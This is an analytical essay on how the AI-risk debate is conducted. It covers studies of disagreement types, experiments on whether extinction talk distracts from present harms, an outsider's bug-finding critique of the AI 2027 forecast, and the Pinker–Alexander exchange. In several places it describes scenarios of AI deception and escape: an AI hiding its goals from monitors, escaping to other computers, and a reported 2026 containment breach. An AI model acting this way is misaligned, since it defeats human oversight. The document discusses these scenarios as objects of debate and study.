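To check the models' work, two doctoral students wrote out the arguments in 30 summaries themselves, then reviewed the models' versions. Both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. But the models had also written the summaries, so the students couldn't notice what a summary had left out of the interview. They also didn't check the later steps, in which the models found the disagreements and sorted them by type.

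The main evidence for those steps is how often the models agreed with one another. On existential risk, the two models that worked separately found the same conflict 74% of the time, and when they did, they agreed on its type 85% of the time. That is respectable, but the types aren't clearly separated. For example, the models labelled "there is no second chance" a fact, although it describes a catastrophe that hasn't happened. If they had labelled more such claims as forecasts, facts would have looked even less important.

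The thousands of pairs also reuse just 193 conclusions. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this and estimate that causal claims exceed their expected share of root disagreements by 11.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from 6.4 to 16.9.

The choice of podcast is harder to allow for. One host chose all the guests, and he likes technical questions. Interviews with union leaders or priests might well produce more disagreement about values. Most of the paired speakers also never argued with each other, although Yampolskiy called LeCun a "Facebook buddy" he enjoys debating. In a real exchange, people can drop a claim or explain what they meant, which would remove some disagreements and reveal others. Some paired speakers were also interviewed years apart, so they may differ partly because the technology had changed. For example, the models compared the investor Ray Dalio in episode 54 with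 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in episode 367.

The study covers only the reasons people gave. Someone might dislike regulation or fear change and defend that attitude with a causal argument about AI, in which case refuting the argument wouldn't change their mind. People who seem to agree may also have different values. LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but their agreement doesn't show how large a chance of it either would accept in return for curing most diseases.

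### Matching the remedy to the disagreement

People often try to resolve disagreements the wrong way, so it is useful to identify whether a disagreement is about values, which more data won't settle, or about a forecast, which a compromise won't make true.

New evidence can settle forecasts if people state them clearly enough. LeCun told Fridman that the abilities needed for human-level AI would take at least a decade to come together. Yampolskiy cited forecasts from prediction markets of AGI in 2026. But nobody can score either forecast until people agree on what counts as human-level AI or AGI. Yampolskiy argued that the systems of the time were already smarter than the average person when averaged over common tasks, so AGI had already arrived by that definition.

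Causal claims can be tested by experiment. For example, LeCun expects people's AI assistants to protect them from manipulative AIs. Researchers could have one model try to manipulate volunteers who are protected by an assistant of equal ability, count how often it succeeds, and then repeat the experiment with a stronger attacker. This would show whether the protection weakens as the attacker's advantage over the assistant grows, though not what a superintelligence could do.

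Clearer definitions would help Andreessen and Yudkowsky. Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk contain no testable predictions and are therefore not science. Yudkowsky described a specific sequence in which an AI finds security flaws, escapes to less protected computers, improves itself there and eventually kills everyone. If they agreed to treat each step as a separate prediction, they could test at least some of the steps. The OpenAI model that broke containment in July 2026 is evidence about the escape step, but it is little evidence about whether an AI would eventually kill everyone.

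Disagreements about values call for negotiation. Altman and Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree partly about whether a change that helps people on average is acceptable when it harms many. They could negotiate how much to compensate people who lose their jobs. Negotiating over extinction is harder, because nobody could compensate the victims afterwards.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

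One of the most common slogans in the debate is that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The claim that these warnings distract people is mainly causal, so it needs a test.

When people asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe, he compared it to telling people to stop discussing climate change because it might hurt the discussion of child labour. He wrote that he would have understood the request if his critics had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible. He also thought that his critics and the people worried about catastrophe should be allies, because both want governments to regulate AI and their infighting mainly helps companies that don't want regulation.

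The comparison shows that the request is unusual, but not that attention is unlimited. A parliamentary committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend the same day on biased hiring software. Bengio's point about allies is stronger, though people who support regulation can want different rules.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) answered the editorial by arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. As a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species, he suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. The 5% that the median AI researcher gave in 2023 is 500,000 times higher. This is a good reason not to dismiss the subject, but it doesn't tell a government how to divide its time. Price proposed working on both kinds of risk together.

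### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, wrote out the full argument that critics usually leave implicit. The argument is that talk of existential risk has four effects and therefore distracts from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

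| Supposed effect | Their main reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. |
| Technology executives dominate policy discussions and ask to regulate themselves | Executives have long been powerful in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. |
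| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | There is little evidence of this. Google's chief executive publicly called his company's biased AI images "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. |
| Politicians focus on future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. |

They also rejected the claim that these effects lead to distraction, since attention to one AI risk can bring attention to others. But they accepted that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data may help reduce discrimination but do little to prevent extinction.

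Their reply about investment is convincing, but their reply about politicians is weaker because it relies on a few examples. A governor who signed deepfake bills might have signed more if nobody had been talking about extinction. The reconstruction also lists four effects, which makes the critics' case look harder to prove than it is, since they need only one that draws effort away from present harms. It may also matter that Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, although that doesn't affect whether the examples are sound.

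### An experiment on 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks from AI. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome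 was within ten years and how much it would matter.

Headlines about existential risk raised how capable people thought AI was of causing such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after existential-risk headlines |
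|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42, just short of significance after correction |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11, not significant |

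Only one of these results looks like distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in the third experiment, with a larger sample, and the fall disappeared. A calculation from their reported figures shows that the third experiment is compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points, but not one of 0.4. A tiny distraction effect is possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least right after people read the headlines.

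Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. But they rated the two as roughly equal in impact, which is strange if they were picturing the end of humanity. A ten-point scale may not capture the difference between mass job loss and human extinction.

In a post on X summarizing the study, Hoes wrote that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the finding but called that phrase "totally inappropriate". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's press release, where she said that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

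### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment tested what individual members of the public think shortly after reading five headlines, not what they think after months of coverage or what editors, funders and legislators do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction. It also cites researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. People can remain just as worried about biased software even if nobody is funding work on it.

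Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction warnings haven't produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, extinction warnings compete poorly for the public's attention, though they could still be effective in getting a minister's.

Measuring distraction in institutions also requires defining it. Suppose a parliament spends 10 hours a year on AI, 9 of them on present harms. Then extinction becomes news, and the next year the parliament spends 40 hours on AI, 16 of them on present harms. A critic could accurately say that the share spent on present harms fell from 90% to 40%, and Bengio could just as accurately reply that the time spent on them rose from 9 hours to 16. Judging whether extinction talk helped or hurt requires knowing how many hours present harms would have received without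 it.

The answer is hard to find in the years around ChatGPT's release, because the product drew attention to every kind of AI risk at once. Researchers have a better chance of finding it by studying a sudden wave of warnings, like the one after Coxon's resignation post. They could compare how much time and money committees, newspapers and funders gave to problems such as deepfakes in the months before and after the wave, although other AI news would complicate the comparison.

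## What has the wider public contributed?

Outsiders have found mistakes in arguments about AI risk, including one whose correction moved a famous forecast by nine months. But finding that mistake took a skilled person weeks of spare time, and there is little sign that ordinary replies on social media uncover similar mistakes.

### What people reply to experts on X

*Exploring the dynamics of interaction about generative artificial intelligence* (Hara, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines what experts and the public say to each other about systems such as ChatGPT. The researchers collected 50,487 posts by 15,291 experts on X and 36,315 replies by 26,878 users, from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to 23 June 2023. They then randomly sampled 99 expert posts with at least three replies each, and sorted those posts and 901 replies by hand into roles.

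| Role | Experts' posts | Public's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles or offers their own knowledge | 26.3% | 2.3% |
| Gathers information from elsewhere for others | 22.2% | 4.7% |
| Judges whether information is accurate | 16.2% | 5.0% |
| Asks a question | 14.1% | 2.4% |
| Only reacts, for example with an emoji | 10.1% | 17.3% |
| Links to other threads or people | 7.1% | 9.4% |
| Corrects an error | 2.0% | 7.3% |
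| Supports someone's position | 1.0% | 10.3% |
| Presses others for fuller information | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| Moves the talk to a related topic | 0% | 15.1% |
| Distracts or trolls | 0% | 9.7% |
| Not in English, or no clear meaning | 0% | 7.4% |

Members of the public corrected experts three times as often as they asked them questions (66 replies versus 22). But about 32% of the replies only reacted, distracted or had no clear meaning.

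Readers seemed to reward the more useful replies. Replies that offered knowledge drew the most likes, answers and reposts, and corrections drew about 2.4 times as many likes as the replies Hara and colleagues compared them with. Among the experts, posts that gathered information or judged its accuracy did well. Corrections got fewer likes, but that result means very little because only two of the 99 posts were corrections. The analysis also didn't adjust for follower counts, which could explain some of the other differences.

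### Were they producing knowledge?

Hara and colleagues conclude that the public are becoming "knowledge co-producers" alongside experts. This claims more than they measured.

The study counted anyone as an "expert" if their profile contained the word "scientist", "researcher" or "professor". When the profiles were grouped by topic, legal experts were the largest group, at 17.9%. AI scientists made up 15.0%, and people whose profiles emphasised things like music, games and being a dad made up 13.5%. An engineer who trained language models wouldn't have counted without one of the three words in their profile.

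Nobody checked whether the corrections were right, either. One was a reply to an expert who was considering ChatGPT as a co-author, and it argued that an AI can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for a paper. That is a sensible argument, but it disputes an opinion rather than correcting an error. The 7.3% is therefore the share of replies that tried to correct somebody. The study counted likes, answers and reposts, but not how often anyone withdrew a mistaken claim.

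People on X also replied less often than the sample suggests. The full collection has about 0.7 replies per post, while the hand-sorted threads have about nine. Finally, the experts mostly discussed education, coding, search and art. None of the seven topics in their posts was catastrophe, and people may well behave worse when the subject is human extinction.

Even a perfect count of roles would not show how much each reply was worth. If one reply in 10,000 exposes a serious mistake, the public could be very useful even though the average reply looks useless.

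### A physicist checks a famous forecast

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills almost everyone in 2030. Nearly a million people visited its website within weeks. The group, the AI Futures Project, also published a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

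Two months later, titotal (2025) criticized that model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist who claims only "some familiarity with AI". They had planned to ignore the project and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading, so they read the model's roughly 300 lines of code.

The model relies on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. If an AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR had found that time horizons were growing exponentially, which means that they doubled at regular intervals. Lifland gave 45% weight to a faster, "superexponential" curve. Titotal's main objection to that curve goes like this:

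1. The time horizon starts at 15 minutes and takes 4.5 months to double.
2. Each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes 4.05 months, the third about 3.6, and so on.
3. These times add up to a finite total, even if the doublings never stop: 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.
4. After 45 months, the AI can therefore do tasks that would take a person forever.
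5. The 15 minutes doesn't appear anywhere in that sum, so the curve reaches infinity on the same date from any starting point.

A Reddit user called mambo-12345 had already tested this by changing the 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The full simulation, which mixes several curves, still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, although the median was 2035. On the superexponential curve alone, an AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds needs about 36 doublings to reach 15 minutes. Those doublings take 44 of the 45 months, and the AI goes from 15 minutes to infinity in the last month. Titotal credited the Reddit user with inspiring a closer look. Their exchange is a better example of the public producing knowledge together than most of the replies in the X study.

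The AI Futures Project replied at length in December 2025 in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easily an AI improves depends on how capable it already is. Under that rule, the 15-nanosecond AI would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

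This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't explain why each doubling should take 10% less time. If each took 5% less, the doublings would take 90 months in total. The original model also included no uncertainty about the 10%. Titotal fitted two different curves to METR's data. Both matched the past almost equally well, but one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

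The AI Futures Project agreed that past data couldn't settle the matter. Its case for the faster curve is mainly conceptual. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, and steady doubling never reaches one, so the doublings must speed up at some point. The group admitted it hadn't developed this reasoning properly before publishing, but concluded that it should have given the faster curve more than 45%. The criticism made the group's argument clearer and the group more confident in it.

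### The bug behind a strange number

The objection that mattered most for the forecast got the least attention at first. The model assumes that AI tools multiply the speed of AI research by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Titotal ran this part of the model backwards and found a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI tools had been slowing research down. But one of the forecasters had estimated that they made progress on algorithms 3–30% faster.

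Lifland posted a first reply within five hours. He wrote that he and Kokotajlo hadn't looked into this part deeply and probably wouldn't, and that the speedup seemed reasonable intuitively. By December, the AI Futures Project had found a bug there. Halfway through the simulation, the code used the geometric mean of the two multipliers:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to apply the same method only to the part above 1:

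1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The code therefore greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. Fixing this error alone made the median arrival date nine months later. Titotal had noticed the symptom and attributed it to an unjustified equation, and the authors then found the cause.

### What the authors conceded and disputed

The authors accepted several smaller points. They dropped one argument for the faster curve after titotal showed that it supported the opposite conclusion. They also agreed that a graph they had shared widely didn't come from the model, and that one benchmark probably didn't belong in their second, more complicated model. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each.

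Each side corrected the other. Lifland checked titotal's draft for factual errors before it was published. Even so, titotal wrongly claimed that the authors' write-up left out a number, and later apologised for calling the supposed omission a falsehood.

Titotal and the AI Futures Project still disagree about whether anyone should use such a model. Titotal thought it had far too many parameters for 11 data points, and advised people to make plans that would still work if they turned out to be badly wrong about AI. The AI Futures Project liked that advice but replied that people can't avoid guessing. Someone who starts law school is betting that AI won't make the degree worthless soon, whether or not they put a number on it.

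Readers discussed the critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, where titotal had also posted it. Ben West asked which better model he should base his decisions on. Gregory Lewis answered that a sensible person would use many models, including some where progress stalls, and give the one titotal criticized very little weight. They disagreed about how to act when all the available models are poor, which nobody can settle by checking code.

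### How the forecasts moved afterwards

The authors fixed all the problems they accepted from titotal and Johnson, and a few they had found themselves. With Lifland's settings, this moved the model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. This is a large change, but 30% is still high enough to take seriously.

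They then replaced the model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Most of the change came from better modelling of how AI speeds up research, the part where titotal had found the strange number, and less came from new evidence about AI. The new simulation also starts in 2012 so that they can compare it with the past, as titotal had done with the old one.

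The model's forecast had moved mainly because its authors had improved the model, but newspaper readers could easily get a different impression. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quoted a post on X in which Kokotajlo said that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts back toward earlier dates, for several reasons. METR had released an improved version of its measurements, and new models had kept up the fast growth seen since 2024, so Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by the new Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for full automation of coding from three years to one.

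| Personal median for the automation of coding | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025, with the new model | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Three months later | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

The definition of the milestone changed slightly after the first row, but both men's forecasts ended up roughly where they had started. In a later update in 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines were slightly shorter again, and that it was somewhat more confident in them because the modelling and evidence had improved.

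The criticism had some effect. The 2026 forecasts rest on better code and more data than the 2025 ones, even where the dates are the same. Titotal was right that the code didn't do what Lifland intended, and that remains true whether superhuman coders arrive in 2027 or 2047.

The criticism had less effect on the story that most people read. Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in episode 50 (2026), that the team did the timelines forecast fairly late and used it mainly to explain its reasoning. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the team made few changes. It did add notes to the website, including one explaining that 2027 had been the team's most likely year and that its medians were later. Someone who had already watched a video about *AI 2027* would probably never see the notes.

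Corrections can also move AI forecasts earlier. The AI Futures Project mentions an older model by the researcher Tom Davidson, some of whose key estimates seem to have been far off. Fixing them moved the model's median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. People who accept only the corrections that suit them will end up with a biased forecast, even if every correction is right.

### A correction that took three days

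Most useful corrections are probably much smaller than titotal's. In November 2025, Brooks and Dupuis (2025) reported in *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)* that 64% of claims about AI on Bluesky were "very negative", compared with 15% on Truth Social. Two days later, a reader named Jonny Spicer pointed out that their own graph showed 64% of Bluesky claims as somewhat negative and 15% as very negative, and that Truth Social had the larger share of very negative claims.

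The next day, Dupuis agreed that this was worth pointing out and described the work as exploratory. He was more confident that Bluesky had very little positive content about AI, which Spicer hadn't disputed. The error concerned the debate about AI rather than AI itself, but people repeat this kind of figure as evidence that one political side hates AI. A mirrored copy of the post still contains the wrong sentence, so its readers have to scroll down to the comments to learn about the error.

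### What made correction possible

In both cases, the authors had published enough for a stranger to check their work. Spicer needed only a graph, but Titotal needed the code, because nobody outside the project could have run the multiplier backwards without it.

Publishing the code wasn't enough by itself to expose the model's problems. *The practical value of flawed models*, a blog post by someone who had also experimented with the simulation, describes setting the chance of superexponential growth to roughly zero because it looked suspicious, but missing many of the problems that titotal found. Hundreds of people had also commented on *AI 2027* before it came out, though most of them probably never opened the code. The person who found the strange number knew little about AI but builds computer models for a living, so "the public" is a slightly misleading name for an expert from another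 field.

The claims were also specific, so an outsider can ask why each doubling takes 10% less time, or why a multiplier was 0.6 in 2022. Hubinger's extinction estimate, by contrast, comes with no working for a physicist to check, so people can only say that they disagree with it.

Finally, the authors responded to criticism. They had advertised rewards for finding mistakes, and in December they returned to a problem they had dismissed in June. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised how both sides handled the exchange. He noted that titotal, the anonymous critic, had shared the code behind the graphs, let the authors comment first and warned readers to expect errors. Such conduct is a better reason to trust a critic than fame is.

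### Who has time to read the replies?

All this took a lot of work. Titotal's critique was almost as long as the document it criticised, and the authors' full response took nearly six months to appear and dealt with about 30 complaints. A researcher who answered every critic this thoroughly would have no time left for research.

Most replies deserve much less attention, but the author has to read them to find that out. Suppose a post draws 1,000 replies in the same proportions as the Hara sample. About 73 will try to correct something and 97 will distract or troll. At a minute each, reading them all takes almost 17 hours, or about 14 minutes per attempted correction. Many of the corrections will be wrong or repeat one another. A researcher may therefore stop reading replies because it takes too long, rather than from fear of criticism.

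Offering a reward for specific errors makes good criticism easier to find. It gives critics a reason to work out exactly what is wrong before writing, and the author can ignore anyone who only says that the forecast is ridiculous. The AI Futures Project paid $500 each for two corrections that helped move its model's median by more than two years.

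## Do debates and structured exchanges change minds?

A stage debate, a series of open letters and eight weeks of organised discussion all changed people's views on AI risk very little. The slower formats did more to show what would change each side's mind.

### A vote that went wrong

The Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023 looked like a good test of persuasion. Bengio and Tegmark defended the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and LeCun and Mitchell opposed it. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 92% said they might change their minds. The audience would vote again at the end, and the side that gained votes would win.

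Then the voting system failed. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post by a viewer who favoured the motion, the organisers had to collect the final votes by email, and nobody knows how many people answered. The video of the event showed 61% for the motion. The organisers later updated their page, and The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023) put the change at 3 percent, which would leave the motion with 64%. Global Nerdy, a technology blog, put the change at 4%. LeCun and Mitchell won by any of these figures, though most of the audience still disagreed with them.

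A change this small could come entirely from who answered the email. If nobody changed their mind, but 50% of the motion's supporters and 57% of its opponents answered, the supporters who answered would make up 33.5% of the original audience and the opponents who answered 18.8%. The motion would then get 64% of the votes cast.

Many more people could also have changed their minds than the net figure shows. If 15% of the audience switched from supporting the motion to opposing it and 12% switched the other way, 27% would have changed their minds, but support would have fallen by only 3 points. The Hub's statement that 3% changed their opinions is correct only if nobody moved towards Bengio and Tegmark.

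Even an accurate count wouldn't show whether people changed their minds for good reasons. The viewer who wrote the post thought LeCun and Mitchell had far weaker arguments but came across as quite convincing. The result had surprised the viewer, and this summary surprised one commenter just as much. Organisers could measure a debate's effect by asking people beforehand for a probability and their main reason, then asking the same people again a month later.

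### One motion, several questions

The motion also didn't specify how likely or how soon a catastrophe had to be. Two researchers could agree on every fact, both put the chance of extinction at 5%, as the median researcher did in 2023, and still vote on opposite sides, one because 5% is alarming and the other because catastrophe is unlikely.

As a result, the debaters often answered different questions. LeCun argued that engineers could give future AI objectives that keep it under control. Tegmark and Bengio wanted to know whether anyone had shown how to do this, and whether everyone who built powerful AI would bother. Even if LeCun was right that the problem has a solution, the motion could still be true, because AI could remain a threat until developers applied that solution.

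Mitchell argued that the case for extinction was speculative and drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Her second point is about priorities, so it could be correct even if the motion is true. Bengio counted people who deliberately misuse AI as part of the threat, and reassurance that machines won't develop dangerous goals doesn't address that.

A moderator could have prevented some of this by asking all four for a probability, a date and the development that would most change their estimate. But a debate with two teams and a vote gives nobody a reason to answer, because a debater who admits that the other side is half right loses votes.

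### A challenge on X and an answer by letter

Two well-known writers have since agreed, during a bitter argument about almost everything else, that live debates are a poor way to find the truth. On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker on X to debate him "anywhere, anytime". He wrote that Pinker had done enough calling people like him "paranoid and preposterous". Podcasters and debating societies immediately offered to host.

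Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He argued that debates with an audience vote reduce a complicated issue to two positions, reward clever one-liners, and depend on who is in the audience. He had taken part in only one, a Munk Debate in which he and Matt Ridley faced Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton. Pinker's side won, but he didn't think anyone had learned much. Alexander had wanted to bet on the outcome, and Pinker asked why they shouldn't bet on checkable predictions instead.

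In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, published on 6 October, Alexander (2026) accepted that such debates are bad for finding the truth. He said he had proposed one because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and wanted to read Pinker's own words to him on a stage and watch him try to defend them. But he also answered Pinker's arguments one by one, and Pinker replied at even greater length on 23 November.

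The letters had an obvious advantage over the debate Alexander had asked for, because they let him quote Pinker's first argument in full before answering it and look up things Pinker had written years before.

### Does "smarter" mean anything?

Pinker first argued that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity, which rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. He also thinks such a system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, so it can't gain unlimited power by thinking alone.

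Alexander replied that he needs only the everyday meaning of "intelligence". In that sense, he argued, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point such systems will surpass people. He accepted that progress must level off eventually, but saw no reason for it to do so just below the human level. He also cited research finding that animal species that do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. He wrote that the AI models that translate best are likewise the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

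This is a good answer to the suggestion that one AI can't be smarter than another in any general sense, but a weaker answer to Pinker's point about experiments. An AI can prove a theorem using only a computer, which is roughly what an OpenAI model did with the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. But it can't find out how a new pathogen spreads without tests, or at least a lot of data from earlier ones. Pinker's argument is therefore strongest against the parts of a catastrophe that involve chemistry, biology and factories, and much weaker against the expectation that AI will outperform people at mental work.

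### Predictions that can now be checked

Alexander's best evidence was Pinker's record. In 2022 both took part in a long exchange about whether language models would keep improving as they got larger. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson recalled that Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Marcus had noticed that models at the time couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander says that Pinker guessed larger models wouldn't solve such problems and that he himself predicted they would, as GPT-4 later did.

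In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI still couldn't tell that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." AI systems' time horizons, as METR measures them, have grown exponentially since then.

Alexander was right about these questions and Pinker was wrong, which is a reason for caution when Pinker says what AI won't be able to do. But none of these predictions was about whether more capable systems will have dangerous goals, or whether people will be able to stop them. Someone could have correctly predicted the abilities of every GPT model and still be badly wrong about extinction.

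Alexander has also made a bolder forecast, *AI 2027*, that nobody can score yet. Readers will soon be able to compare it with events, though he and his coauthors gave median dates later than the scenario's.

### Six steps to extinction

Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, attacked the scenario itself. In its darker ending, the AI pretends to be aligned, cures most diseases and ends poverty before it releases biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker noted that Alexander had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Then he listed what would have to happen:

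1. Somebody builds an AI that can invent weapons far beyond human ability.
2. It acquires the goal of killing every person, or a goal that requires this.
3. It hides that goal from the engineers who build, test and monitor it, and escapes their control.
4. It gets the physical means to kill over 8 billion people, including those on islands and in submarines.
5. It overcomes governments, armies, health services, other AIs and everybody who wants to live.
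6. It carries out the whole plan without a fatal mistake.

Pinker calculated that for all six events to have a 30% chance of happening, each would need a probability of about 82% (0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30). That sounds implausible for events this strange. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of all six happening would be only 1.6%.

The calculation is correct, but each number has to be the probability of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. An AI that can invent such weapons and fool its makers is also more likely to defeat an army. If the first two steps have a 50% chance each and the other four have a 90% chance each after that, the total is about 16% (0.5² × 0.9⁴). The last two steps also overlap, since an AI that has overcome all resistance has already carried out most of its plan.

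Pinker's list is still useful, partly because readers can see which step they reject. In 2023 he complained that people worried about AI throw in "one dubious assumption after another" (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023), and by 2026 he was numbering the assumptions. He also has a strong point about literal extinction. Taking control of the world's governments might require persuading or defeating a few thousand people, but killing everyone requires finding even the people in submarines. Someone could therefore reasonably give a 20% chance to humanity losing control and a far smaller chance to nobody surviving.

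One of Pinker's remarks could mislead readers. Just after discussing Alexander's estimates of extinction, he wrote that *AI 2027* gives 2027 as the most likely year. That was its most likely year for the arrival of AI at or above the human level. The passage Pinker quoted at the top of his letter puts the killing in 2030.

The fifth step seems to contain a crux. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard in the novelist's voice, noticed that Pinker treats AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard. Alexander expects people to give AI control of chip and electricity production themselves. If he is right, AI won't have to defeat the people who run the factories. Researchers can observe some of this as it happens, for example by tracking how many power stations and chip plants could still operate if their AI systems went offline.

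### Whose honour was at stake?

Alexander objected to Pinker's conduct as well as his arguments. He accused Pinker of saying, or helping to spread, claims that people fear AI only because they are male, that nobody can trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles", and that others should laugh them out of the room. Pinker apologised for any accidental offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, but insisted that he had never called Alexander names. He said he had called most of the doomsday scenarios preposterous, and that attacking an idea isn't the same as attacking a person.

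That defence works for "preposterous", which describes a scenario, but not for a claim that people hold a belief because of their sex or the way they live, since such a claim is irrelevant to whether the belief is true. Pinker's 2023 remarks fall in between. He criticised a way of reasoning, but he attributed it to parts of the rationalist and effective altruism movements, to which Alexander visibly belongs. Unsurprisingly, Alexander took this personally, even though Pinker hadn't named him.

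Neither Pinker nor Alexander gave up a main conclusion in his letters. Four days after his second letter, Pinker appeared on Michael Shermer's podcast in an episode called *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*. But the letters showed that the two agree about more than their posts suggested. According to Robbins, both think AI is dangerous, and both want governments to regulate it but not ban it. However, she also reports that Alexander sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as the alternative if alignment research fails.

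Private correspondence may be easier to learn from. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania published an earlier email discussion with Pinker and wrote that this and a conversation with the economist Robin Hanson had shifted his views "quite a bit". He had no audience to impress during the email exchange. But he had just written an article arguing that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, so he was already moving toward Pinker's view.

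### Prizes for persuasion

Alexander and Pinker had little to gain by agreeing. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, tried to change those incentives in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting events, estimated the chances of various catastrophes. They worked alone first, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at another team's reasoning. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

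Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 today, so the organisers also asked participants to predict what the other groups would say. This rewards people for understanding their opponents, though it can't show which group is right.

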